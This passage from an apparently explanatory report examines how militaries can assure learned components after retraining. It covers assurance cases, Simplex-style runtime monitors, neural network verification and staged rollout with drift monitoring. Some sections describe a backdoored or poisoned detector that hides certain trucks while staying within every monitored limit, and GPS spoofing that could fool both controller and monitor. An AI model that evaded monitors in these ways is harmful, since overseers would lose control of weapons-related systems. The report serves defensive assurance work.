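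The inequality is much less useful after retraining. In the earlier example of 1,000 pictures, the old detector got 92 per cent right and the two versions disagreed on up to 10.5 per cent. The inequality therefore guarantees only that the new detector gets at least 81.5 per cent right, although it actually scored 94. It also doesn't help with rare mistakes, because a disagreement rate of 3 per cent is 30 times a limit of one mistake per 1,000 buses.

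Software can do some of the work that follows. In the framework from *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), developers attach an estimated cost to each piece of evidence when they first write the case. After a change, they rank the reopened claims by that cost and by how much safety depends on them, and decide whether each needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) goes further and computes the lowest-cost set of evidence that would support a change to a program. But it takes as given which old evidence still applies, which is the main difficulty for a retrained network.

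### Agreeing on updates before they exist

If the army starts this analysis only when a new model arrives, its aircraft will keep missing trucks while it debates the test requirements. It could instead approve a plan in advance that sets out which changes the contractor may make, how to test them and what results are good enough.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed civilian scheme of this kind. The maker of a medical device normally has to apply again before making a significant change. A law passed in December 2022 lets it submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application, and the FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI two years later. In the plan, the maker lists the specific changes it intends to make, sets out how it will gather data, retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes,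 separately and together. If an update follows the plan and passes the tests, the maker can release it without a new application. The device must keep its intended use, and an update outside the plan generally has to go through the normal process.

For the truck detector, a plan might allow retraining on pictures of new paint patterns if the network, label list and threshold stay the same. It might require a detection rate of at least 90 per cent overall and no fall of more than 3 percentage points in any one condition. It could also require a comparison on the real chip, two range flights and the signature of a named officer. The plan would not cover a new base model or flying at night. The retrained detector from the earlier example would not meet these requirements, because its detection rate for green trucks under trees fell by 25 percentage points.

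The limits must also cover a series of updates. If each release may lose 3 points under trees from the previous one, five releases could lose 15 points without breaking the rule. The plan should therefore compare every release with the first approved version as well as with the last. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a template for such cases. It combines a comparison of the old and new versions with an argument that the update and rollback mechanisms work, and it sets alert thresholds for performance in service. The evidence must be dated and linked to earlier versions.

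Such plans are easier to use in medicine than in war. Hospitals replace their scanners and patients change over time, but diseases do not deliberately evade detection, as an enemy can. A plan that covers new paint would not cover an enemy who starts hiding trucks under netting or building decoys, so the army would have to return to the normal process when time is short.

### Aviation rules and British defence rules

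Civil aviation has long approved software on evidence about its development, but its rules for learned components are new. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with a concept paper on systems that assist a human, which *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes as the agency's first usable guidance. In 2024 EASA extended the guidance to systems that work in a team with a human, and in November 2025 it began consulting on detailed provisions for trustworthy AI.

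The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard for machine-learning components in aircraft (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). It was still a draft in late 2025, and its first edition covers only models that finish training before they enter service. A military buyer could borrow useful methods from the draft, but could not then ask a contractor for a certificate under a settled standard.

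The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) sets rules for changes to models, separating what staff must do from what they should do. When somebody updates a model, for example with new training data, the tests must cover existing behaviour as well as new behaviour, partly to catch catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Before anyone reuses or retrains a model, the person who owns the risk must have enough information about its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses.

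Recompiling comes under separate rules. If staff have tested the model on different computing hardware from that in service, they must analyse and address the differences. After a substantive change to the system that hosts the model, such as a new processor or operating system, they must show that the model still performs satisfactorily. Users must take part in testing updates and retrained systems. The team must also repeat its ethical risk assessment if a material change to the system's scope or outputs suggests a different level of risk.

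Under JSP 936, a team therefore needs more than an argument after retraining, but not a full retest. The document does not specify the number of regression tests and requires monitoring only "at an appropriate rate". MOD calls it an aiming point because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Some are now available, including a Defence AI Centre handbook with templates and checklists. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, says the handbook treats assurance as a repeating cycle. But *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the US think tank CSIS, observes that Britain still buys AI through a process built for physical platforms, which assumes that a product changes little after delivery.

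### A good-looking case for an unsafe aircraft

In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft only a few years earlier. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that work on the safety case had become "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", as *Ethical Assurance* (2021) recounts. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they missed a fire hazard that earlier modifications had helped to create.

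*CoDefeater* gives the Nimrod as an example of confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Assurance cases are prone to this because their authors start from the conclusion they want to reach. The risk is greater when they reuse evidence, since every claim that stands saves money and brings the release forward. An engineer deciding whether last year's range flights still count knows that the project manager would prefer them to count.

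The usual remedy is to make people look for defeaters, which are doubts about the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under Assurance 2.0 a case is incomplete until the team has refuted each doubt or accepted it as a remaining risk. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), several reports describe engineers using defeaters on real systems. Looking for defeaters should help if somebody outside the project raises the doubts, but a team that wants to finish can record only a few easy ones and refute them.

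Independent review is another safeguard, but *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that people usually review cases by hand, which is slow and demands a lot of expertise. With weekly updates, reviewers would have a few days for each one. They may also reach different verdicts. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that the lack of objective criteria for an acceptable case came up in discussions with industry and other interested groups. Suppliers may also want to hide their part of the case to protect trade secrets, so the army might see the claim that the base model is sound but not the evidence for it.

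Nobody has shown conclusively that assurance cases make systems safer. *Ethical Assurance* cites Sujan and Habli, who explain that statistically meaningful data are hard to obtain and that practice varies so much between industries that researchers cannot separate the effect of the case from that of the surrounding safety culture. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft shows that a bad case can give false comfort, but it is little evidence of how much a good one helps. The argument for reusing evidence therefore rests mainly on logic and engineering experience.

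### Links that nobody drew

Change-impact analysis finds only the dependencies that somebody has recorded. Suppose the retrained detector draws twice as many boxes per picture, most of them false alarms. The radio software has not changed, so the claim that boxes reach the operator within two seconds appears to hold. But the extra boxes could overload a weak radio link and delay every message. The analysis would reveal this only if the assurance case listed the number of boxes as an assumption.

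The problem is worse inside the network. In ordinary software, engineers can often trace a requirement to particular lines of code and so argue that a change elsewhere does not affect it. The MOD acknowledges that this traceability is often lost in machine learning. The detector uses nearly all its weights on every picture, so in an accurate assurance case every claim about what it recognises depends on the whole weights file. All of those claims must therefore be re-examined after any retraining.

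Some advocates of reuse would count how often the old and new models give different outputs in each condition, and re-examine only the claims about conditions where they differ. But this requires running new tests on the updated model. An army that wants more of its claims to remain valid after an update has to make fewer of them depend on the model's weights. It could have hand-written code enforce the most important limits, whatever the detector's output.

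## The view that the system should limit what its learned part can do

A short hand-written program that stops a vehicle in front of a wall is much easier to verify than a network with ten million weights that has to recognise the wall. Engineers who hold this view therefore let the learned part do the difficult work but have a small, verified part that can override it. If the safety proof does not depend on how the learned part behaves, it also holds for every later version, including one that somebody has tampered with. After an update, the army would then only have to show that the new version does its job well enough to be worth installing.

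### The Simplex design

The usual way to build a system that limits what its learned part can do is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while the system runs.

1. An untrusted controller, here a neural network, proposes a steering and speed command several times a second.
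2. A monitor measures the truck's state, such as its speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle.
3. A switching rule lets the network's command through only if the truck could still stop safely afterwards.
4. Otherwise a trusted backup controller takes over and brakes in a straight line.

The monitor, the rule and the backup need strong evidence, but the network needs much less. The network must also be unable to interfere with the other parts. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that puts the backup and the switching logic on a separate chip, and applies the design to malware inside the untrusted controller. Poisoned weights are a similar threat because they also produce bad commands from inside a component the buyer meant to use.

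Even the backup doesn't always need to be proved safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The system accepts a new command only if it has also found a safe plan to follow afterwards. Otherwise, it follows the last safe plan it stored. In one case study, neural networks kept a group of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. With this design, the program that checks the plans must be proved correct instead.

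ASTM International, a standards body, published a standard for this approach, F3269, in 2017. It covered unmanned aircraft with "complex functions", which are too complicated to assure in the usual way. The 2021 edition extended it to aircraft systems in general. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) adds a condition for monitors that rely on data the complex function has processed. Developers must either assure that processing to the monitor's standard or move it into a separate part. A truck whose monitor gets its obstacle distances from the learned detector would fail this condition.

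Following F3269 does not by itself get an aircraft certified. In April 2024, Colonel James Valpiani, who ran the US Air Force Test Pilot School, told reporters that aircraft controlled by machine learning had no route to flight certification, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024).

### When the monitor has to act

Suppose the truck drives at $v = 20$ metres per second (72 km/h) and can brake at $a = 5$ m/s². Half a second, $\tau$, passes between the monitor's measurement and the moment the brakes bite. The truck needs

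$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 10 + 40 = 50 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, so the monitor must act when the nearest obstacle is 50 metres away. The formula contains no weights, so retraining the network does not change the answer. Other things do.

| Situation | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| Steady 20 m/s on a dry road | 50 m |
| The network accelerates at 3 m/s² during the half-second delay | 57 m |
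| Steady 20 m/s on a wet road, braking at 4 m/s² | 60 m |
| Steady 10 m/s on a dry road | 15 m |

A sound rule must allow for the acceleration in the second row, because a faulty or tampered network might speed up towards the wall. If the monitor used the dry-road figure of 50 metres in the rain, the truck would hit the wall at about 9 m/s. The army can therefore retrain the network without redoing the proof, but it must recheck the proof if it fits different tyres, carries heavier loads or changes the range sensor.

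Limiting the learned part in this way makes the system safer but also more cautious. A truck that must keep 57 metres clear in front of it cannot drive through a village at 20 m/s, and it will arrive late if it often brakes for harmless objects such as bushes. An update can make these delays worse without invalidating the safety proof, since a poor network may trigger the backup every few minutes.

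### Blending instead of switching

A hard switch also makes it difficult to operate close to a limit, as a fighter pilot often has to. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a program called Guardrails that takes over gradually. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level 180-degree turn. From the prediction it calculates a safety margin $h$, which falls to zero when the manoeuvre would only just stay within the limits. It then mixes the operator's command with the backup's:

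$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{operator}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

As the margin shrinks to zero, $\lambda$ rises from close to 0, where the operator flies freely, to 1, where the backup has full control. A larger $\beta$ makes the program step in later and more sharply.

The team tested Guardrails in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the Test Pilot School uses for experiments. On five flights covering 14 test points, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed above the floor of 18,700 feet, below the ceiling of 22,700 feet and on the right side of a virtual fence. It exceeded its g-limits by fractions of a g because its response was more complicated than the simplified model used in the calculation. Singletary and colleagues explain that a wider margin or a better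 model could remove the overshoot, but it shows that the guarantee depends on how accurately the model represents the aircraft. Because all the bad commands came from a person, the tests did not show how well the program would work with a learned controller that pushes against a limit many times a second.

### Aircraft that override their pilots

The best operational evidence for overrides comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects human pilots. The system compares a fighter's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. It waits until the last instant because Air Combat Command requires it to act only when it has to.

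The US Air Force lost 34 F-16s in crashes of this kind between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to an Air Force statement on DefenceTalk. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that one of those saved was a trainee who had passed out under high g-forces. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 crashes into terrain. A count of saves can't confirm this developer's estimate because it leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

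Auto GCAS supports the main idea of this view, since it works without modelling what the pilot is thinking. But pilots rarely fly at the ground, whereas a badly retrained network might do so on every flight. Auto GCAS would then have to intervene far more often than it does now, so even a small failure rate would matter.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A has also flown with learned agents in control. Its protection system dates from the late 1990s, and engineers did not change it when they prepared the aircraft for machine learning in 2022. According to The Air Current, the aircraft monitors more than 200 limits. When it approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

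Between 1 and 16 December 2022, AI agents from two research programmes flew the X-62A test aircraft 12 times. Engineers could load a different agent in minutes, and one of the teams could revise its agents with flight data and fly them again within hours. An official in that team gave much of the credit to the safety trips, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Advocates of run-time limits hope for this kind of update cycle.

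DARPA's dogfighting programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, by the Pentagon's count. Over those flights the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 per flight, as Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reported. The agents then fought mock battles against a crewed F-16, at distances down to 2,000 feet. The safety pilots did not use their switch to disengage the AI at any point in these dogfights. (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 flights before the dogfights.)

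How much of this record is due to the limits is unclear. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the team also trained and tested the agents to avoid collisions and stay within the flight envelope, so the pilots may have had little to correct. The public accounts of the programme do not give a count of safety trips, which would help to separate the two explanations. The count of changed lines of code does not show how often the team retrained the agents' weights.

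The tests had a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet, but an agent could keep to both limits and still fly in a way that pilots disliked. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies involved, says that early agents closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. Human pilots noticed this and suggested a rule for the closing speed, which engineers added to the training.

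The X-62A also has a trained pilot on board as a backup, which a small surveillance aircraft lacks. The Air Force has kept people in the cockpit while expanding the tests. Pilots monitored the agents when AI-controlled flights began on other modified F-16s in July 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*). An uncrewed aircraft would need an automatic backup, such as climbing to a safe height and flying home, and that backup would need its own proof that it works with a jammed link or a failing engine.

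D'Urso (2026) reported in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that, in April 2026, agents on the X-62A used a real infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights. A limit on height or separation would prevent a collision during such an intercept, but it would not stop the agent from intercepting the wrong aircraft.

### Alarms for unfamiliar pictures

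For the surveillance aircraft's truck detector, engineers might therefore want a monitor that checks the camera's pictures. An out-of-distribution detector gives each picture $x$ a score $s(x)$ for how much it differs from the training pictures, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $t$. One common score is the distance between the list of numbers the network uses to represent the picture internally and the lists for the most similar training pictures. A truck in a new paint pattern should score high.

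A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar pictures but also flags more ordinary ones. Researchers often set $t$ so that the alarm catches 95 per cent of the unfamiliar inputs, and report the share of ordinary inputs that it flags by mistake. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, notes that a detector with no useful information has a false-alarm rate of about 95 per cent on this measure. A buyer therefore can't judge a claim of "95 per cent detection" unless the supplier also gives the false-alarm rate. For one of the benchmark's nine kinds of anomaly, the method with fewer false alarms was worse at ranking anomalous inputs above normal ones, so a buyer has to decide which matters more, and how quickly the alarm must respond.

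An alarm with a respectable false-alarm rate can still be unusable in the field. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the alarm catches 95 per cent of those but also flags 20 per cent of ordinary pictures. Out of 100,000 pictures, it will flag 95 unfamiliar ones and 19,980 ordinary ones, so fewer than one alarm in 200 will be real. At ten pictures a second, the operator would get about two false alarms every second and would soon turn the alarm off.

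A detector can also be wrong about familiar pictures. The retrained detector missed green trucks under trees, which were well represented in its training pictures, so an alarm for unfamiliar scenes would probably not have gone off. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses the more useful problem of predicting when an object detector has missed something important to safety.

An alarm of this kind also loses the main advantage of Simplex. Retraining leaves the truck's stopping distance the same but changes the network's internal numbers. If the alarm uses those numbers, the army would have to set its threshold and measure its false alarms again for each new version of the detector. An alarm that uses only the raw picture would avoid this, but it could not take account of which pictures the detector is likely to get wrong.

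### Proofs about the network itself

Mathematical proofs can cover every input within a defined range, which no set of tests can do. The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For example, if one unit computes $z = 2x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, then $z$ must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The method repeats this calculation for every unit up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "military truck" is above the highest possible score for every other label, no change within the input ranges can alter the answer.

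The ranges tend to grow too wide because the method treats related numbers as if they were independent. For example, it would put $x_1 - x_1$ between −0.2 and 0.2, although the answer is always zero. More exact tools split the problem into cases according to whether each unit is on or off. Fifty undecided units could produce $2^{50}$ cases, or about a million billion, but good tools rule out most of them early.

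The size of network these tools can handle depends on the claim being proved. ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones, uses networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units each. For networks of that size, researchers can prove claims about whole ranges of speeds and distances. The annual competition for verification tools has also included problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but these concern limited changes to particular pictures. Researchers can't formulate a general claim about military trucks for the tools to prove, because nobody has defined mathematically what all pictures of one have in common.

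Verification tools can also show that a network fails. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), several tools took about 6 to 18 seconds to find an input that violated the required property on each of a series of problems, while others returned no answer. A contractor would have to rerun such a tool on every release. Even then, a proof that slight changes in pixel brightness cannot change a label does not cover a repainted truck.

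*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes full verification of realistic systems with learned parts as infeasible, so it recommends verified limits during operation to complement testing and proof. This works well for the self-driving truck because the army can verify the stopping rule without verifying the network.

### Mistakes that a simple monitor cannot see

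A range sensor can measure the distance to a wall, but no simple instrument can detect whether a lorry belongs to the enemy. Hand-written rules can reject some absurd answers. From 500 metres, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels sees a seven-metre lorry as about 14 pixels long. A program can therefore reject a "lorry" that appears 40 pixels long at that distance, because it would have to be 20 metres long, but a civilian lorry of ordinary length would pass the check.

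A second recognition system could do better, but it would also need to be assured. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* warns that if the switching decision itself involves judgement under uncertainty, assuring the whole scheme may be at least as hard as assuring the complex function alone. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the design from control to perception, drawing on the idea that different algorithms or sensors are less likely to fail in the same way. This is promising for obstacles, since a laser can detect that something is in the road without identifying it, but deciding whose truck it is still requires recognition.

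It is also unclear what the backup should do about a doubtful label, because reconnaissance has no safe state equivalent to stopping a truck on the road. If the backup deletes the box, the operator may miss a real truck. If it passes on every doubtful box, the operator has more to check and may overlook the important one. Where the detector guides a weapon, holding fire protects the lorry driver but may leave the army's own soldiers exposed.

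The army can still limit the consequences of a wrong label. It could require a person to confirm every target, or block the release of weapons inside marked areas around hospitals. These rules still apply after any update because they do not depend on the weights. They reduce the harm from a false identification but do not help when the detector misses a target. A detector with a backdoor could leave striped trucks off the operator's screen while the aircraft stayed within every limit on height, speed and position.

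The monitor can fail as well. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) examined the hazards of a neural-network controller held within collision-avoidance and geofence limits, and listed scenarios with a common cause. GPS is a plausible common cause. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. If a drone's learned pilot and its monitor both depend on GPS, an enemy who fakes the signal can mislead both at once. The terrain map and the monitor's code also have suppliers, so they need the same signatures and records that the army demands for the weights.

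The approach helps least with language models that advise staff. Suppose a model condenses 200 intelligence reports into a page for a commander. A simple program can check that every map reference on the page appears in one of the reports, but it cannot check whether the model left out an important one. Withholding the page is not a safe default, because the commander may then have to decide without it. The army can deny the model any power to issue orders and rely on a staff officer to catch its errors, but the officer would have to read all 200 reports to check the summary properly.

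## The view that fast updates and watching in service give the best protection

A detector that no longer recognises the enemy's trucks needs a new model, because hand-written limits can keep an aircraft above a safe height but cannot improve recognition. Supporters of this view think the best protection is to replace a failing model quickly, watch how the new one does, and put the old one back if it does worse. They see slow approval as a danger in itself, because aircraft keep flying with the failing model until the new one is approved.

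Much of their evidence comes from Ukraine, where both sides adapt quickly. The best-known figures on how much effectiveness a weapon loses as it goes out of date are for Excalibur, a GPS-guided US artillery shell. In March 2024 Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Congress that 70 per cent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6 per cent did six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. The Washington Post later reported a similar fall, but over months. Excalibur has no learned component, and jamming probably defeats a GPS receiver more completely than paint defeats a detector. Nobody seems to have published before-and-after figures for a recognition model in Ukraine, so how fast such models go out of date there is still a guess.

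Ordinary software also becomes less safe with age, because attackers keep finding flaws in it. *Continuous delivery, continuous advantage* (Kroger, 2026) gives the example of a fielded system with 100 vulnerabilities and a new build with 90. An official who rejects the build as "not secure enough" leaves the army using the system with 100. Kroger's company sells fast software delivery, but the comparison is fair as long as the new build doesn't contain worse flaws than the ones it fixes. That condition is harder to check for a model. The retrained detector made fewer mistakes overall than the old one, but still lost a quarter of the green trucks under trees.

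### The 30-day rule

The main official statement of this view is a strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), which Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. He told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest AI models in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future model purchases. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also listed authorisations to operate, and test and evaluation, among the "blockers" to eliminate, and ordered a board to meet monthly with the power to waive any requirement not in statute. In a speech three days later he said the department would treat such barriers as operational risks, according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

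The rule concerns commercial models such as chatbots, so it doesn't directly cover a truck detector that a contractor builds for the army. The reasons for updating also differ, because a detector gets worse when the enemy repaints its trucks, while a chatbot summarises reports as well as it did before its maker released a better one. Attackers may still learn new ways to trick the chatbot. For fighting units, Hegseth asked more generally for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

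Hegseth ordered metrics for deployment speed, use and effect on missions, but the unclassified text does not require staged release or rollback. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, its advice to contractors, the law firm Holland & Knight expects the choice of supplier to depend more on how often a company updates its models and how they perform in use. A supplier that spends three weeks looking for negative flips could then lose to one that skips the search, unless the buyer counts flips as part of performance.

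The Pentagon's chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, gives some idea of how quickly the department now adds new models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that other companies' models would follow soon. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT and Grok went live on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

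*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported months of security testing before the launch. The Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency take part in such testing, according to *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Military Times, 2026). Both models were new to the portal, which is for unclassified office work, so this did not test the 30-day rule for updates. Still, the months of testing suggest that approval would have to become much faster before the rule could work.

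Being able to replace a model quickly also helps a buyer who loses a supplier. Early in 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over how it could use the company's models, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. Vincent reports that a federal judge ruled in August that those actions were illegal. Any unit that relied on the products had needed a substitute well before the ruling.

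### Approving the release process

An ordinary authorisation to operate covers a system roughly as it was when officials assessed it. The Pentagon's AI chief said in September 2026 that such approvals can take up to 18 months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. If a supplier released a new version every month, the assessed version could be 18 releases behind by the time it was approved.

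Under continuous authorisation, the official approves the team, its release process and its monitoring, and the team can then send out any update that passes the agreed checks. Under a 2022 Pentagon memorandum, the team must monitor its security controls continuously, be able to respond to attacks as they happen, and use an approved method of building software. Kroger complains that many organisations treat the authorisation as a certificate to obtain once, when the point is to keep meeting these conditions.

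For the truck detector, the contractor's system would sign each retrained model, check its records, compare it with the old model on stored pictures and release it if it passed. The army has to insist on the picture comparison, because authorisation covers security, not how many trucks the model finds. The Department of War's September instruction on software makes this easier by requiring operational testers to accept automated test results and data from systems in use, provided these are realistic enough. It also requires rollback or recovery mechanisms, and protection of the release system as critical infrastructure.

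Aircraft that are often offline weaken the monitoring. If one has been out of contact for two weeks, the official's information about it is two weeks old. The army could have each aircraft store its logs and transfer them on landing, and could set a maximum age for the logs. An aircraft with older logs would keep its current model but could not receive a new one until technicians had read them.

The Pentagon set up Software Fast Track in April 2025 to speed up the approval of software from outside suppliers. The Department of Defense's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025) described the existing procurement systems as slow, with little or no view of the supply chain.

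1. An outside assessor examines the supplier on 12 risk factors, which range from its cybersecurity to its finances.
2. The supplier submits its own SBOM and a second one from the assessor.
3. The Pentagon uses AI to compare the two lists, and checks the data if they differ. DevX quotes Katie Arrington, then acting as the Pentagon's chief information officer, on this step.
4. The Pentagon decides whether to approve the software.
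5. Monitoring continues after approval, according to slides by Carpenter (2025), in *Software Fast Track Initiative*.

Comparing two SBOMs is a sensible check on code, because the assessor can scan it independently. But neither list has to cover the training pictures, so the two could match exactly even if the model was faulty.

Companies raised more ordinary problems in the more than 400 responses to the Pentagon's request for comments. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization*, they warned that the volume of SBOM data would be unmanageable without automation and that older systems would struggle to qualify. Independent assessors with enough staff and the security clearances to examine classified software are also hard to find.

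The Pentagon is trying to automate more of the work. It has been piloting AI agents that do parts of the authorisation paperwork, Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley*. In October 2026 the US Army announced a scheme to have AI vet suppliers' code in an isolated environment, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*.

### Running the new model silently

In shadow mode, the aircraft runs the new detector alongside the old one. The operator sees only the old detector's boxes, and the aircraft stores the images where the two disagree.

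Suppose each model needs 60 milliseconds per picture and the camera takes ten pictures a second. The chip has 100 milliseconds for each picture, but running both models takes 120. If it runs the old model on every picture and the new one on every fifth, the average falls to 72 milliseconds. A two-hour flight produces 72,000 pictures, so the new model processes 14,400. If the models disagree on 7 per cent of those, the aircraft stores about 1,000 pictures, or 100 megabytes at 100 kilobytes each. That is a lot to send over a weak radio link, but technicians can copy it after landing.

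Shadow mode therefore suits aircraft that are often offline, as long as they come back. Aircraft that don't return may have met the strongest defences or the newest camouflage, and their pictures are lost with them. The method also misses any truck that both models overlook. The comparison is even weaker for a model that steers, because the new model's commands would have changed the aircraft's path and therefore what the camera saw next.

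### Starting with a few aircraft

The next step is to let a few operators rely on the new model. An army with 200 aircraft might send it to ten, then to 50, then to the rest. If the update is bad, the first stage exposes 5 per cent of the fleet.

The signed manifest can list the serial numbers of the aircraft that may install the update. Each aircraft checks its own number, so the restriction works even without a data link. The army should widen the release after a set number of logged flights rather than after a week, since some of the ten aircraft may not have flown or reported by then. After 200 flights without a software crash, for example, the $3/n$ rule puts the crash rate below about 1.5 per cent.

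The choice of aircraft also matters, because ten aircraft that all serve in a quiet sector may never meet a truck with the new paint. Choosing them at random within several units gives a fairer comparison, but operators in the same unit then work with detectors that have different weaknesses, so every report needs to include the model's version number. While the ten are being tested, the other 190 aircraft continue to miss striped trucks.

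### How soon anyone would notice

Once the model is in use, a drift alarm warns that it may be getting worse. Some alarms work without correct labels. The aircraft can track how many boxes the model draws per hour and with what confidence, then send these figures home when it has a link. Twenty such figures take up about 80 bytes. They are hard to interpret in a war, because if the number of boxes halves, the enemy may have repainted its trucks so the model misses them, or may have moved them.

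A firmer alarm uses labelled outcomes, meaning boxes for which somebody later finds out what the object was. Suppose 2 per cent of the boxes marked "military truck" are wrong, and the army wants to know if that rises to 4 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching the rise. With $p_0 = 0.02$ and $p_1 = 0.04$, the number of outcomes it needs is

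$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 \approx 390$$

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for the 5 and 80 per cent. The army would expect about eight errors in 390 outcomes at the old rate and 16 at the new one. With many fewer outcomes, chance could easily hide the difference. A unit in heavy fighting may never confirm 390 boxes, and one that confirms three a day would need 130 days, by which time the enemy may have repainted its trucks again.

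Repeated checks make this worse. If the army runs a fresh check every week, an alarm with a 5 per cent false-warning rate will give two or three false warnings a year. Cutting that rate to 1 per cent raises the required number of outcomes to about 600.

Large failures are much easier to detect. If the share of wrong boxes jumped from 10 to 40 per cent, 13 outcomes would be enough to reveal the change. Monitoring in service can therefore catch a disastrous update within days, but a model that has become twice as likely to mistake a lorry for a target could go unnoticed for months.

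Supporters can reply that the army has many aircraft. If 100 of them each yield one confirmed box a day, the army can collect 390 outcomes in four days. Pooling their results works when the problem is the same everywhere. If the enemy has repainted trucks in only one sector, the fleet's average will barely change.

Measuring missed trucks requires a different method, because people check the boxes the detector drew and rarely look where it drew nothing. Analysts can go through a random sample of the raw footage. To notice a rise in the share of trucks missed from 10 to 15 per cent, they need a sample containing about 250 trucks. If one picture in 50 contains a truck, that means looking at 12,500 pictures, which takes about 17 hours at five seconds each. An army could do that every week, provided the aircraft bring back the footage and the analysts can recognise what the detector missed.

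### Going back to the old model

A small aircraft can easily store both the old and new models, at 11 megabytes each. If the new model fails to load or keeps crashing, a simple program can switch to the old one without an order. But the aircraft cannot detect that the new model has missed a truck, so somebody at the base has to notice a fall in accuracy and send a rollback order, which jamming may block.

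Rollback also conflicts with the rule that an aircraft should refuse older versions. One solution is to treat each new model as provisional. The signed manifest names the one earlier version the aircraft may return to. After a set number of good flights, the aircraft confirms the new model and stops accepting the old one.

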